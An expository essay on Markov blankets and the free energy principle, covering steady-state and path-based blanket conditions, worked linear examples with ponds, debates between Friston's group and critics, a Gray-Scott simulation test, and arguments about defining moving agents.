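In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) sort the states of a cell and its surroundings into four groups. The external states, $\eta$, are those of everything outside the cell, such as the nutrients in the water. The sensory states, $s$, are those of the cell's surface. The active states, $a$, are those of the machinery that moves or reshapes the cell, such as the protein filaments under its membrane. The internal states, $\mu$, are those of the rest of its interior. Sensory and active states together make up the blanket, $b=(s,a)$. This division is called the particular partition, after "particle", which in this literature means a thing's internal and blanket states together.

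The groups change over time according to four coupled equations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot\eta&=f_\eta(\eta,s,a)+\omega_\eta\\
\dot s&=f_s(\eta,s,a)+\omega_s\\
\dot a&=f_a(s,a,\mu)+\omega_a\\
\dot\mu&=f_\mu(s,a,\mu)+\omega_\mu
\end{aligned}
$$

A dot means a rate of change, each $f$ is a fixed function, and the $\omega$ terms are independent random noise. External states appear only in the first two functions and internal states only in the last two, while sensory and active states may appear in all four. External states therefore can't act directly on active or internal states, and internal states can't act directly on sensory or external states. The theory relies on this sparse coupling.

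In a cell, the influences form a loop. Nutrients bind to the surface, the surface alters the chemistry inside, the chemistry extends the filaments, and the filaments move the cell to water with different nutrients. Pearl's rules for reading independence off a graph apply only to graphs without loops, so determining which variables screen off others requires a probability distribution as well as the equations. Friston and colleagues consider two distributions, one over states at a single moment and one over whole histories.

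### The blanket condition at steady state

The first is a steady-state density. Imagine a huge number of identical cells, each in its own dish. Every cell keeps moving and changing, but at steady state the share of dishes in any given configuration stays the same. The blanket condition on this density is

$$p(\eta,\mu\mid s,a)=p(\eta\mid s,a)\,p(\mu\mid s,a),$$

so someone who knows the cell's sensory and active states learns nothing more about its surroundings by looking inside it.

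Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, give a small example with one external, one blanket and one internal variable. They are jointly normal with mean zero, and the inverse of their covariance matrix is

$$\Pi=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&2&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A zero in this matrix means that two variables are independent given the third, so the zeros in the corners express the blanket condition. The external and internal variables have a correlation of 1/3, which drops to 0 once we know $b$.

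This condition concerns prediction rather than influence. Da Costa and colleagues give equations of motion that have exactly this steady-state density, even though the external and internal variables act on each other directly and strongly. The internal variable pushes the external one down, the external one pushes the internal one up, and together these effects leave the density unchanged. Conversely, sparse coupling produces a blanket at steady state only under further conditions.

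### Conditioning on the blanket's history

The later version of the condition uses whole histories, or paths. Let $\eta_{0:T}$ stand for everything the external states do between time 0 and time $T$, and similarly for the other groups. If $x_0$ is the starting state of the entire system, the condition is

$$p(\eta_{0:T},\mu_{0:T}\mid b_{0:T},x_0)=p(\eta_{0:T}\mid b_{0:T},x_0)\,p(\mu_{0:T}\mid b_{0:T},x_0).$$

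Friston and colleagues derive this from the four equations, without assuming a steady state. The probability of a history depends on how much noise is needed to produce it, and each equation contributes a term for its own noise. The first two terms involve external and blanket states, and the last two involve blanket and internal states, so no term contains both $\eta$ and $\mu$. Fixing the blanket's path therefore splits the probability into an external factor and an internal one. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) reformulates the whole principle in terms of paths.

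Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, explain the result intuitively by treating the blanket's known path as a force driving two separate subsystems. This explanation works only if no blanket variable responds directly to both sides, but their equations allow such variables. A wall that takes in heat from both a room and the street is a collider, like the staircase lamp, so knowing its history makes the room and the street dependent. Splitting the blanket into sensory and active states prevents this, because the outside then drives only the sensory states and the inside only the active ones.

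The path version needs the membrane's full history. An event an hour ago may have left traces both inside the cell and in the water around it. If the membrane has since returned to normal, its present state no longer accounts for the correlation between those traces. Beck and Ramstead therefore note that systems with this pattern of influences generally don't have a blanket in their steady-state density.

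### From a blanket to a belief

For a system whose steady-state density satisfies the blanket condition, Da Costa and colleagues argue from the blanket to inference in several steps. We can follow these steps in their three-variable example.

Each blanket state fixes a probability distribution over external states. If $b=2$, the external variable has a mean of −1 and a variance of 0.5. The blanket state also fixes a distribution over internal states, which in this example is the same. Write $\hat\eta(b)$ and $\hat\mu(b)$ for the two averages. A synchronisation map is a function $\sigma$ that converts the average internal state into the average external state:

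$$\sigma(\hat\mu(b))=\hat\eta(b)\quad\text{for every }b.$$

Here both averages are $-b/2$, so $\sigma$ leaves its input unchanged. In the nervous system, an image on the retina corresponds to a typical scene and a typical pattern of activity in the visual cortex, and $\sigma$ would map the pattern to the scene.

We can now assign a belief to every internal state. Let $q_\mu(\eta)$ be the normal distribution with mean $\sigma(\mu)$ and the same variance, 0.5. An internal state of −1 then stands for the belief that the external state is around −1, which is what a statistician who saw $b=2$ would conclude. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) use "belief" interchangeably with "probability density", rather than in the everyday sense of holding something to be true.

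Free energy measures how well the belief fits and how unusual the system's state is:

$$F(b,\mu)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\mu(\eta)\,\big\|\,p(\eta\mid b)\big)-\log p(b,\mu).$$

The last term, including its minus sign, is the surprise of the blanket and internal states, which is large when they are improbable. The divergence can't be negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise and equals it when the belief is exact. For $b=2$, free energy is lowest at the average internal state, −1. An internal state of 0 raises free energy by two nats, one because the belief is wrong and one because that internal state is less probable.

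The system's motion supplies the remaining step. If the strength of the noise doesn't depend on the state, and the circulation is equally uniform, the drift at steady state has the form

$$f(x)=(\Gamma+Q)\,\nabla\log p(x),$$

where $x$ is the state of the whole system. The matrix $\Gamma$, set by the noise, pushes the system towards more probable states, and $Q$ makes it circulate among equally probable ones. After a disturbance, the system therefore tends to return to states with low surprise. Da Costa and colleagues simulated systems that started from improbable blanket states. Average free energy fell almost steadily, although circulation could raise it for a while, and in one run the predictions became accurate after about 100 time steps. As they point out, the fall simply reflects the fact that probable states have low free energy.

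Their result about exact inference applies to average internal states, but a cell has only one internal state at a time. In the three-variable example, random variation in the internal state leaves the belief it encodes 0.5 nats from the correct one on average. A fixed belief with a mean of zero and the same variance would be only 0.25 nats away, so an observer who read beliefs off the internal state in this way would do worse than one who ignored it. The internal variable contains 0.085 bits of information about the external one, compared with 0.29 bits in the blanket. A larger interior can narrow the gap, which averages 0.05 nats with ten internal variables that respond to $b$ in the same way but have independent noise.

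### Conditions beyond the blanket

A blanket alone does not guarantee a synchronisation map. Suppose a cell's surface registers warmth and light, but its interior responds only to warmth, while conditions outside vary with both. Two surface states with the same warmth but different light then have the same average interior but different average surroundings, so no function can recover the average surroundings from the average interior. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, for their Gaussian systems, a map exists if and only if no two blanket states conflict in this way. Such conflicts almost never occur when there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables and the connections between them are random. Friston and colleagues use a slightly different construction and require the internal states and the active states each to outnumber the sensory states. They therefore restrict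 the straightforward form of the principle to large things with complex interiors.

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) lists three requirements for the steady-state argument: the whole system must have a steady-state density, that density must satisfy the blanket condition, and a smooth synchronisation map must exist. Even the first is demanding. In Pearson's simulation of chemical spots that grow and divide, the density would be a function of about two million variables.

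Even when the mathematics is valid, interpreting it as inference is a choice. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) assumes noisy dynamics, a steady state and a blanket, and derives from them a tendency towards probable states. De Vries then says that treating internal states as the parameters of a belief "is not forced by the dynamics themselves". More than one assignment of beliefs is possible, and for an artificial agent the designer chooses which to use.

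Beck and Ramstead derive the free energy principle without assuming a steady state or a particular law of motion. They use maximum caliber, which picks the probability distribution over paths that has the most entropy while matching given constraints, in this case statistics of the blanket's path. Two objects count as the same type if their blankets behave the same way, whatever is inside. De Vries contrasts this derivation from probability theory with Friston's original derivation from physics, though both assume the blanket.

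### How active inference adds action

So far the blanket has only supplied information. Da Costa and colleagues add action by calculating the average active and internal states for given sensory states. In the Gaussian case, these averages minimise free energy. They also minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations from a target, which is how engineers describe many controllers. Here the target is the system's overall average state. A cell that usually has a certain salt concentration therefore counts as preferring it, and its corrections after a disturbance count as actions to restore it.

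Planning requires a view of the future. According to *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), internal states minimise the free energy of present and past observations, while active states minimise expected free energy, which evaluates what an action is likely to bring about. In de Vries's version, the expected free energy of a plan $u$ is

$$G(u)=\underbrace{\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{q(x\mid u)}{\hat p(x)}\right]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\left[-\log q(y\mid x)\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}},$$

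where $x$ is the future state of the world, $y$ is what the agent will observe and $\hat p(x)$ describes the states it prefers. Risk is high when a plan leads away from preferred states, and ambiguity is high when it leads to states in which observations reveal little.

De Vries illustrates this with a robot footballer whose view of the ball is blocked. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the robot has no preference between them. Its preferences give its current position a weight of 0.6 and a position further to the side 0.4. If it stays, the risk is 0.74 bits, and what it sees amounts to a coin flip, which adds one bit of ambiguity. If it steps aside, the risk rises to 1.32 bits but the ambiguity falls to zero. The totals are 1.74 and 1.32 bits, so it should move to see the ball before trying to kick it. (De Vries's full criterion also includes terms for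 habits and for departures from learned predictions.)

The blanket alone does not imply this behaviour. De Vries obtains the ambiguity term by building into the agent's model a prior that favours informative states, along with another that keeps the agent's options open. The agent's preferences are also separate inputs. In other work on planning, the blanket is an assumption about how an agent's model is structured. In *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026), the assumption is that actions affect what the agent observes only by changing the hidden state of the world.

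### The charge that a blanket fits anything

In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) reject the claims that the free energy principle is a general principle and that active inference can explain every biological and cognitive process. As Pearson summarises their argument, a theorist can impose a blanket on a system after the fact and then redescribe its dynamics as inference, whatever those dynamics are. If every system can be described this way, the description does not distinguish organisms from other systems.

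The three-variable example illustrates this, because nothing in its matrix identifies $\mu$ as the inside of a cell. If we exchange the labels $\eta$ and $\mu$, every number stays the same, so the water infers the state of the cell exactly as well as the cell infers the state of the water. Beck and Ramstead accept this symmetry, noting that a blanket's statistics describe both how the object responds to the environment and how the environment responds to the object.

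*One person's modus ponens* (2022), a reply to Raja and colleagues, accepts that their argument is valid but rejects one of its premises, and argues that later work on the principle answers their concerns. Beck and Ramstead concede more, writing that a blanket merely indicates one possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts, "and nothing else". On this view, finding a blanket around a cell is not evidence that the cell thinks, and the scientific work is to show that one division describes the system better than others.

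The charge is weaker if a researcher has to name the blanket in advance. Pearson did this with the flow of chemicals across a spot's boundary, and found that it failed to screen off the inside from the outside. He kept that choice throughout, since switching to whichever variables gave the best result would have been the after-the-fact fitting that Raja and colleagues warn about. Researchers can therefore test the blanket condition for a given division of a system, but it is hard to show that the system has no blanket at all, because other divisions could be tried.

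### Testing a principle and testing a model

Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, objects that the principle is "an unfalsifiable tautology", and notes that its proponents agree. This alone doesn't make it worthless. Noether's theorem, which derives a conservation law from each continuous symmetry of physics, is a tautology too, but anyone who tries to explain why a spinning molecule keeps its angular momentum ends up more or less proving it. But Byrnes knows of no claim about how the brain works that is easier to understand with the free energy principle than without it.

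One of Byrnes's examples is a thermostat. In active inference terms, it predicts that the room will stay at a constant temperature, and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what would happen if the thermostat's spring were sticky, or if two thermostats had to agree before the heater came on. People who think of a thermostat as a feedback controller can answer easily, and he doubts that the language of prediction would help them. That language also blurs the difference between a thermostat and a weather-forecasting supercomputer, which builds an explicit model of the future.

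He also objects to specific hypotheses presented as consequences of the principle, such as the claim that an agent minimises free energy by learning a model of its environment. An organism in a perfectly uniform environment would have nothing to learn, yet the principle would still apply to it. The definition of the synchronisation map supports his objection. If the average external state is the same for every blanket state, a map that sends every internal state to that single value meets the definition. The organism then has a "belief" in the technical sense, but the belief never changes and contains no information about its surroundings.

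Friston and colleagues reply that the free energy principle was never meant as a falsifiable theory of how things behave. They compare it to the principle of least action. Physicists use that principle to derive equations of motion, but they can calculate a ball's path from it only once they specify the ball's kinetic and potential energy. The free energy principle likewise needs a generative model, a joint probability distribution over observations and their causes. A specific generative model of a cell or a person amounts to a specific theory, which experiments can refute. Ramstead and colleagues similarly describe the principle as a modelling method rather than a claim about what things really are.

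The reply addresses the charge of unfalsifiability but doesn't show that the principle is useful. A reader of Byrnes's post made a similar defence, arguing that most of his complaints would apply equally to Hamiltonian mechanics, another very general formulation of physics. Byrnes answered that physicists encounter Hamiltonian mechanics whenever they solve practical problems, and that nobody claims it implies that stars burn hydrogen. Also, the energies in a ball's equation of motion come from a few quantities, such as its mass, that can be used to predict its next throw. In Friston and colleagues' account, by contrast, the generative model is the steady-state density itself, so a theorist can always obtain one by recording what a system usually does. The model risks being wrong only if it also predicts something new, such as how the system will respond to a disturbance it has not yet met.

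Like defenders of the free energy principle, Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, treats the principle as a mathematical construct and active inference as the falsifiable theory. But some researchers doubt that the predictions of active inference differ enough from those of rival theories for an experiment to provide evidence against it. Recent studies have looked for cases where they do.

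## When local interaction produces a Markov blanket

Wentworth and Friston both infer Markov blankets from local interaction. In Wentworth's argument, distant regions influence each other only through the space between them, so that space must contain a blanket. In Friston's, the inside and outside of a cell influence each other only through its surface, so the surface should be a blanket. This reasoning works if we know the surface's whole history and no part of the surface responds to both sides. If we know only its present state, the two sides usually remain dependent, though often weakly.

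### Three ponds on a stream

Suppose a stream runs through three well-stirred ponds and replaces the water in each about once an hour. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the concentrations of a pollutant in the ponds, measured as deviations from their long-run averages. Each pond receives water from the one upstream, and rain washes in random amounts of pollutant:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot x_1&=-x_1+\omega_1\\
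\dot x_2&=x_1-x_2+\omega_2\\
\dot x_3&=x_2-x_3+\omega_3
\end{aligned}
$$

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, analyse linear systems of this kind, which settle into a joint normal distribution. Let $J$ be the matrix of influences, with one row for each pond's rate of change. If the noise is equally strong in every pond, we can choose units in which the steady-state covariance matrix $\Sigma$ satisfies $J\Sigma+\Sigma J^{\mathsf T}=-2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For the three ponds,

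$$
J=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&0\\1&-1&0\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac32&\tfrac78\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac78&\tfrac{15}8\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The first and third ponds have a correlation of 0.18. Pond 1 affects pond 3 only through pond 2, so we might expect the present concentration in pond 2 to screen them off from each other. But the covariance that remains once we know $x_2$ is

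$$\tfrac14-\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac78}{\tfrac32}=-\tfrac1{24},$$

which corresponds to a partial correlation of about −0.04.

The remaining dependence comes from the past. Suppose we visit the ponds on two days and find the same concentration in pond 2 but more pollutant in pond 1 on the second day. On that day, pond 1 had probably been raising pond 2's concentration, so pond 2 was probably cleaner an hour or two earlier. Pond 3 contains water that left pond 2 at that time, so it is probably slightly cleaner than on the first day too.

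A complete record of pond 2 removes the dependence. Solving the third equation gives

$$x_3(t)=\int_0^\infty e^{-s}\,\big[x_2(t-s)+\omega_3(t-s)\big]\,ds.$$

We know the $x_2$ part exactly from the record, and the rest is rain that fell on pond 3 independently of the other two ponds. Even if we know only pond 2's concentration now and an hour ago, the partial correlation between ponds 1 and 3 shrinks to −0.013.

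Weaker coupling also reduces the remaining dependence. If we multiply both influences by $c$, the remaining covariance is $-c^4/(16+8c^2)$, so halving the coupling makes it 12 times smaller. More dependence remains if pond 2 instead feeds both of the other ponds. Given pond 2's present concentration, the other two then have a partial correlation of 0.2, because both still contain water it released earlier. They are again independent given its full history.

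### Influence in both directions

Now suppose that the ponds lie in a row between two large lakes, and that channels let neighbouring bodies of water mix in both directions. The lakes stay at the average concentration. Each pond's concentration moves towards the average of its two neighbours:

$$
J=\begin{pmatrix}-1&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac12&-1&\tfrac12\\0&\tfrac12&-1\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Here the present value of $x_2$ is enough. When $J$ is symmetric and the noise is equal, the covariance equation gives $\Sigma=-J^{-1}$, so the inverse covariance matrix is $-J$. Its corner entries are zero because ponds 1 and 3 don't exchange water directly, so the correlation between them falls from 1/3 to zero once we know $x_2$.

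However, learning pond 2's history as well makes the outer ponds dependent again. Their influences on pond 2 add together, so its past movements are evidence about the sum of their concentrations. This reduces the variance of the sum by 10% but provides no information about the difference, which gives the outer ponds a partial correlation of −0.05. The same thing happens with the staircase lamp, where learning a common effect makes its causes dependent.

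Screening by the present value is exact only because the influences are symmetric. If they have strength 0.6 in one direction and 0.4 in the other, the partial correlation given $x_2$ is −0.003 instead of zero, so the blanket is no longer exact, although the difference would be hard to detect.

### Graphs unrolled in time

The mixing ponds influence one another in loops, and Pearl's rules don't apply to graphs with loops. We can remove the loops by giving each pond a separate node at every time step. Each node then has arrows to the next step's nodes for the same pond and for any other pond it influences. Every arrow goes forward in time, so the graph has no loops and d-separation applies.

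For the one-way stream, the graph shows why the present value of pond 2 isn't enough. One active path between the outer ponds is

$$x_1(t)\leftarrow x_1(t-1)\leftarrow x_1(t-2)\to x_2(t-1)\to x_3(t),$$

which avoids $x_2(t)$ altogether. Another is

$$x_1(t)\leftarrow x_1(t-1)\to x_2(t)\leftarrow x_2(t-1)\to x_3(t),$$

which becomes active because $x_2(t)$ is a collider with a known value. The first path makes the outer ponds' concentrations rise and fall together, while the second makes one tend to fall when the other rises. In the symmetric system, the effects of all such paths cancel. The present value of $x_2$ is therefore a statistical blanket there but not a structural one, and changing the numbers can destroy it.

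The full history of pond 2 is a structural blanket in the one-way stream. Any path to pond 3 has to leave pond 2 along an arrow, and the node it leaves from has a known value and is not a collider on that path. With mixing in both directions, this fails because of paths such as

$$x_1(t)\to x_2(t+1)\leftarrow x_3(t).$$

Pond 2 is now a shared child of its neighbours, and knowing its history activates these paths.

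A second middle pond solves the problem. One middle pond, $b_1$, mixes with pond 1, and the other, $b_2$, mixes with pond 3. No node in either middle pond's history is then a child of both outer ponds, so the two histories together screen off the outer ponds from each other. This also follows from Wentworth's definition of a blanket as a cut. If we draw a line between $b_1$ and $b_2$ through all time steps, arrows cross it in both directions. The nodes where these arrows start form the blanket, so it has a layer on each side of the line. With only one middle pond, any such line makes an outer pond part of the blanket.

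Wentworth's blankets around a toaster are of this kind. The surface of a ball of spacetime surrounds the toaster in time as well as space, and the arrows that cross it have sources on both sides. His step from local physics to a blanket is therefore valid, but the blanket includes much more than the state of the air around the toaster at one moment.

Friston's division of a cell's surface into sensory and active states also ensures that the inside and outside have no shared child, even without separate spatial layers. The surface's history therefore screens off the inside from the outside, given the state at the start of that history.

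### The dispute over steady states

The original steady-state argument for the free energy principle requires the present state of a cell's surface, not its history, to serve as the blanket. Critics showed that the pattern of influences alone doesn't guarantee this. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) largely accepted this point in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, a reply to a critique by Martin Biehl and colleagues. In their view, the principle covers only systems that have both the right pattern of influences and a blanket at steady state, so the task is to find out which systems have both.

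Aguilera and colleagues conclude that few do. They start with weakly coupled linear systems and calculate the entry of the inverse covariance matrix that should be zero. For an external variable $\eta$, an internal variable $\mu$ and equal noise of unit strength, the leading term is

$$H_{\eta\mu}\approx-\tfrac14\sum_b J_{\eta b}J_{\mu b},$$

where the sum runs over the blanket variables $b$. Each term multiplies a blanket variable's influence on the outside by its influence on the inside. The problem is therefore greatest when blanket variables act on both sides, like the pond that feeds two others.

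The term vanishes in a one-way loop, where the outside affects the sensory states, which affect the inside, which affects the active states, which affect the outside. But even in such a loop, stronger coupling generally makes the inside and outside dependent, and only perfectly symmetric influences guarantee an exact blanket. Aguilera and colleagues consider such symmetry unrealistic for organisms, which affect their surroundings differently than their surroundings affect them. Their calculation also shows that as coupling weakens, the dependence shrinks at least as fast as the square of the coupling, so weakly coupled systems can still have good approximate blankets.

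Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, a reply to this critique, derive an exact condition. It uses the matrix $Q$, which describes how a system circulates among equally probable states. If an internal variable has no direct influence on an external one, the two are conditionally independent given all other variables if and only if

$$\sum_{i\ne\eta}Q_{\eta i}H_{i\mu}=0.$$

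The symmetric ponds have no circulation, so every term is zero. In the one-way stream, the sum for ponds 1 and 3 has two terms of opposite sign, with sizes 0.220 and 0.183. Their difference, 0.037, is the entry of the inverse covariance matrix that prevents a blanket. Heins and Da Costa agree with Aguilera and colleagues that, in general, the absence of direct influence doesn't guarantee a blanket.

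The two camps also largely agree about the role of history. *Embracing sensorimotor history* (Virgo, Rosas and Biehl, 2022) argues that there is rarely reason to expect internal and external states to be independent given only the present sensory and active states, but that under mild assumptions the history of those states is enough. *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) traces the mistaken expectation of independence to networks without loops or time. In living systems, recurrent interactions spread dependence across the boundary.

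The disagreement is mainly about how common blankets at a single moment are outside linear models. In *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (2021), Friston, Heins and colleagues gave the example of two coupled Lorenz systems, each a chaotic system with three variables. One variable from each system formed the blanket, and the other four were independent given these two when the researchers approximated the steady state by a normal distribution. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022), Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues simulated ten million trajectories without this approximation and found that the two sides remained dependent. They note that the earlier paper claimed a blanket only for the approximation.

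They also studied networks of six binary variables that influence one another with random strengths. When the influences were symmetric, the system reached equilibrium, meaning that a film of it would look statistically the same when played backwards, and the blanket was exact. With asymmetric influences, dependence across the boundary tended to increase with distance from equilibrium. Living things are out of equilibrium, so this is evidence against assuming they have exact blankets. But both examples have only six variables, and defenders of the free energy principle expect blankets mainly in much larger systems.

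### Approximate blankets in large systems

Friston, Heins and colleagues proposed this expectation as the sparse coupling conjecture in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*. Under the conjecture, in large enough nonlinear systems with a steady state, variables that don't influence each other in both directions are conditionally independent, with negligible exceptions.

Heins and Da Costa suggest that in a large system with short-range interactions, most entries of $Q$ and $H$ might be zero. A row of one matrix and a column of the other would then rarely have non-zero entries in the same positions, so their condition would usually hold. In nonlinear systems, the circulation between two variables must also not depend on other variables elsewhere.

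But this argument is largely circular, because a zero in $H$ already means that two variables are conditionally independent given the rest. Local influence also doesn't ensure that $Q$ is sparse. In the one-way stream, $Q$ has a non-zero entry for ponds 1 and 3, which don't influence each other directly. A convincing version would start with the influences and show that $Q$ and $H$ become sparse in realistic large systems.

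Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, aims for an approximate result, in which a weak blanket need not separate every variable on every timescale. For example, an organism constantly exchanges material with its surroundings, but these fast exchanges may barely affect the slower variables by which we recognise it. Only the slower variables need to be nearly independent of the outside.

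Sakthivadivel measures departure from a blanket by the sum in Heins and Da Costa's condition, divided by the largest value it could have. The proof treats the terms as independent random numbers with an average of zero and a fixed maximum size. In a system of $n$ variables, the probability that the scaled sum for a given pair exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size is then less than

$$2e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

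With 10,001 variables and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about $4\times10^{-22}$, small enough to cover every pair in the system.

However, the scaling weakens the conclusion. If 10,000 terms are each +1 or −1 at random, their average is typically about 0.01 in magnitude, but their sum is about 100. Conditional independence requires the sum to be zero. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that the theorem concerns how close a system is to having a blanket relative to its size. The sum could remain small if locality makes all but a few terms zero, but that would have to follow from the system's physics rather than from the number of variables.

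The assumption that the terms are independent and have zero average also needs support. Sakthivadivel justifies the zero average by arguing that fast interactions cancel out over longer timescales, and describes the result as covering a particular class of complex systems rather than physical systems in general. The theorem is therefore a reason to look for approximate blankets in large systems, but whether a given boundary is an approximate blanket must be settled empirically.

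An approximate blanket can also improve as it gets thicker. If the one-way stream has two middle ponds instead of one, conditioning on the present concentrations in both leaves a partial correlation of −0.013 between the first and last ponds, compared with −0.04 for one middle pond. Part of this improvement comes from the greater distance, since the correlation before conditioning also falls, from 0.18 to 0.08.

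### A test on self-replicating chemical spots

In October 2026, Pearson published a test of the blanket condition in a much larger system. In the Gray–Scott model, two chemicals diffuse across a surface and react. A substrate flows in steadily, and an activator consumes it to make more of itself. With suitable settings, the activator forms spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die. These spots have boundaries and persist by exchanging material with their surroundings, so they seem good candidates for having Markov blankets.

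Pearson simulated the model on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, where a typical spot had a radius of about 20 pixels. From 500 snapshots of one long run, he collected about 96,000 instances, each a single spot at a single moment. He summarised the inside of a spot by the average activator concentration in its core, and the outside by the average in a ring 24 pixels wide around it. He chose the flux, the net flow of each chemical across the boundary, as the blanket.

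The inside and outside shared 0.075 nats of information. Conditioning on flux raised this to 0.130 nats, an increase of 73%, whereas conditioning on a blanket would have reduced it to zero. Conditioning on the concentrations at the boundary reduced it only to 0.061 nats.

Pearson attributes the rise to flux being a collider. Diffusion carries a chemical from higher to lower concentrations, so the flux depends on the difference between the two sides. If we know this difference, we can use the concentration on one side to estimate the other. Conditioning on flux weakened the correlation between inside and outside from −0.24 to −0.19, so a linear test would have been misleading. Only the nonlinear measure showed that the total dependence had increased.

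The result did not seem to come from how he identified the spots. With a different method, conditioning on flux still raised the dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. Crowding, spot size and influences shared by a whole snapshot didn't explain it either. The correlation given flux was about four times stronger in older spots than in the youngest third, which suggests that the correlation builds up over a spot's life.

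He then added a band of the surrounding field to the blanket and measured the dependence between the inside of the spot and a ring just beyond the band. As a control, he did the same for disks of similar size in places without spots.

| Width of band (pixels) | Remaining dependence, empty disks (nats) | Remaining dependence, spots (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No band, flux alone | 0.217 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
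| 16 | −0.008 | 0.032 |
| 24 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| 40 | −0.006 | 0.004 |

True values can't be negative, so those below zero reflect estimation error. The first figure for spots differs from 0.130 because the outer ring was measured differently. A band about one spot radius thick therefore screens off the inside almost completely. But the empty disks needed only 16 pixels, so such screening doesn't indicate an organism, let alone inference. Pearson regards it as an ordinary consequence of diffusion over short distances.

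The model's settings help to explain the width. In an empty region, the inflow of fresh substrate makes a small steady disturbance fade over about 14 pixels, so a somewhat wider band should contain most of the local traces that the two sides share. Distance alone may also explain some of the decline, as it does in the ponds, since a thicker band puts the outer ring farther away. Pearson found that the correlation given flux was already concentrated within about one radius of the boundary.

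Pearson also calculated a free energy for the spots, although flux had failed as a blanket. The free energy rose before a spot divided and dropped at division, as he had originally expected. It had a correlation of 0.93 with a simple measure of how much a spot's profile differed from the average. Free energy can therefore behave as the theory leads us to expect even when the proposed boundary is not a blanket.

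Pearson's study has several limits. The inside and outside variables are averages over regions that depended on the concentrations themselves, which could have created some of the dependence he found. Had the regions been fixed in advance, replacing the averages with fuller descriptions could only have increased that dependence. A fuller description of the boundary might also have screened the inside from the outside better. The simulated dynamics contain no noise, which Friston's steady-state argument assumes, and Pearson tested only one setting of one model. Most importantly, he conditioned on the boundary at a single instant. The ponds show that this can leave dependence that a record over time would remove, so the failure of flux to screen the inside from the outside does not rule out a blanket made of histories.

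## Markov blankets around things that move

Pearson located each chemical spot again in every snapshot, because spots grow, divide and change shape. Pearl's definition of a Markov blanket doesn't allow this, because the blanket is a fixed set of variables that a modeller chooses without knowing their values. In 2023 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that no such set can mark out an agent, because where an agent goes depends on what it meets.

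### A woodlouse on a row of cells

A row of five floor cells at three successive moments gives a graph of fifteen nodes, each describing one cell at one moment. A woodlouse starts in cell 3. A coin flip decides which end of the row a lamp lights up, and the woodlouse walks away from the light at one cell per step. If the light is on the right, the woodlouse goes to cell 2 and then cell 1. If the light is on the left, it goes to cell 4 and then cell 5.

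Suppose we want a set of nodes that contains the woodlouse and nothing else. Cell 3 at the first moment certainly belongs in it. If we add all four nodes that the woodlouse might occupy later, two of them will be bare floor whichever way it goes. If we add only the two on the left, the set misses the woodlouse's later positions half the time, and if we add none, it always misses them. The fit gets worse on longer walks. If a coin flip decides every step of a ten-step walk, the woodlouse might occupy any of 66 nodes, but it occupies only 11 on each walk.

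Markov blankets can handle predictable motion. If the light always came from the right, the woodlouse would occupy the same diagonal strip of three nodes every time. When the motion is unpredictable, watching the woodlouse doesn't solve the problem, because conditional independence is a property of the probabilities before anyone looks. Someone who has seen every cell has no uncertainty left, so any set of nodes is trivially a blanket. We could instead build a graph with one node for the woodlouse at each moment, wherever it is, but then we would already have picked out the woodlouse, which we were supposed to use the blanket to do.

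Martin Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), contains an earlier form of this argument. Its main example is the glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that all update by the same simple rule. The obstacle to defining a glider as a set of nodes is that it can occupy different sets in different possible histories. Motion alone would not be a problem, since a set of nodes can include different cells at different moments. Biehl therefore defines entities as spatiotemporal patterns, which are sets of nodes together with particular values, so that different histories can contain different entities.

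*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) uses these patterns to define action. An entity acts if another entity could have occupied the same cells in identical surroundings and differed at the next step. The difference may be in the values of the cells, as when a woodlouse curls up on the spot, or in which cells the entity occupies, as when it walks. If the light alone determines which way the woodlouse walks, the walk is not an action, because the same surroundings always lead to the same step. The walk would be an action if its direction also depended on the woodlouse's hunger.

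A model that represents an agent as a fixed set of variables can describe the agent curling up but not walking. Biehl and Polani's definition covers both, but it drops the Markov blanket condition, so the inside doesn't have to be independent of the outside given anything. It also leaves open which patterns count as entities.

### A blanket that follows the skin

Wentworth replied that Demski's argument applies only to structural blankets. A statistical blanket could be the temperature of the woodlouse's skin, wherever the skin is. This temperature is a function of the whole row of cells, and the cell it depends on varies from one history to another. Demski accepted the point and marked the post as no longer endorsed.

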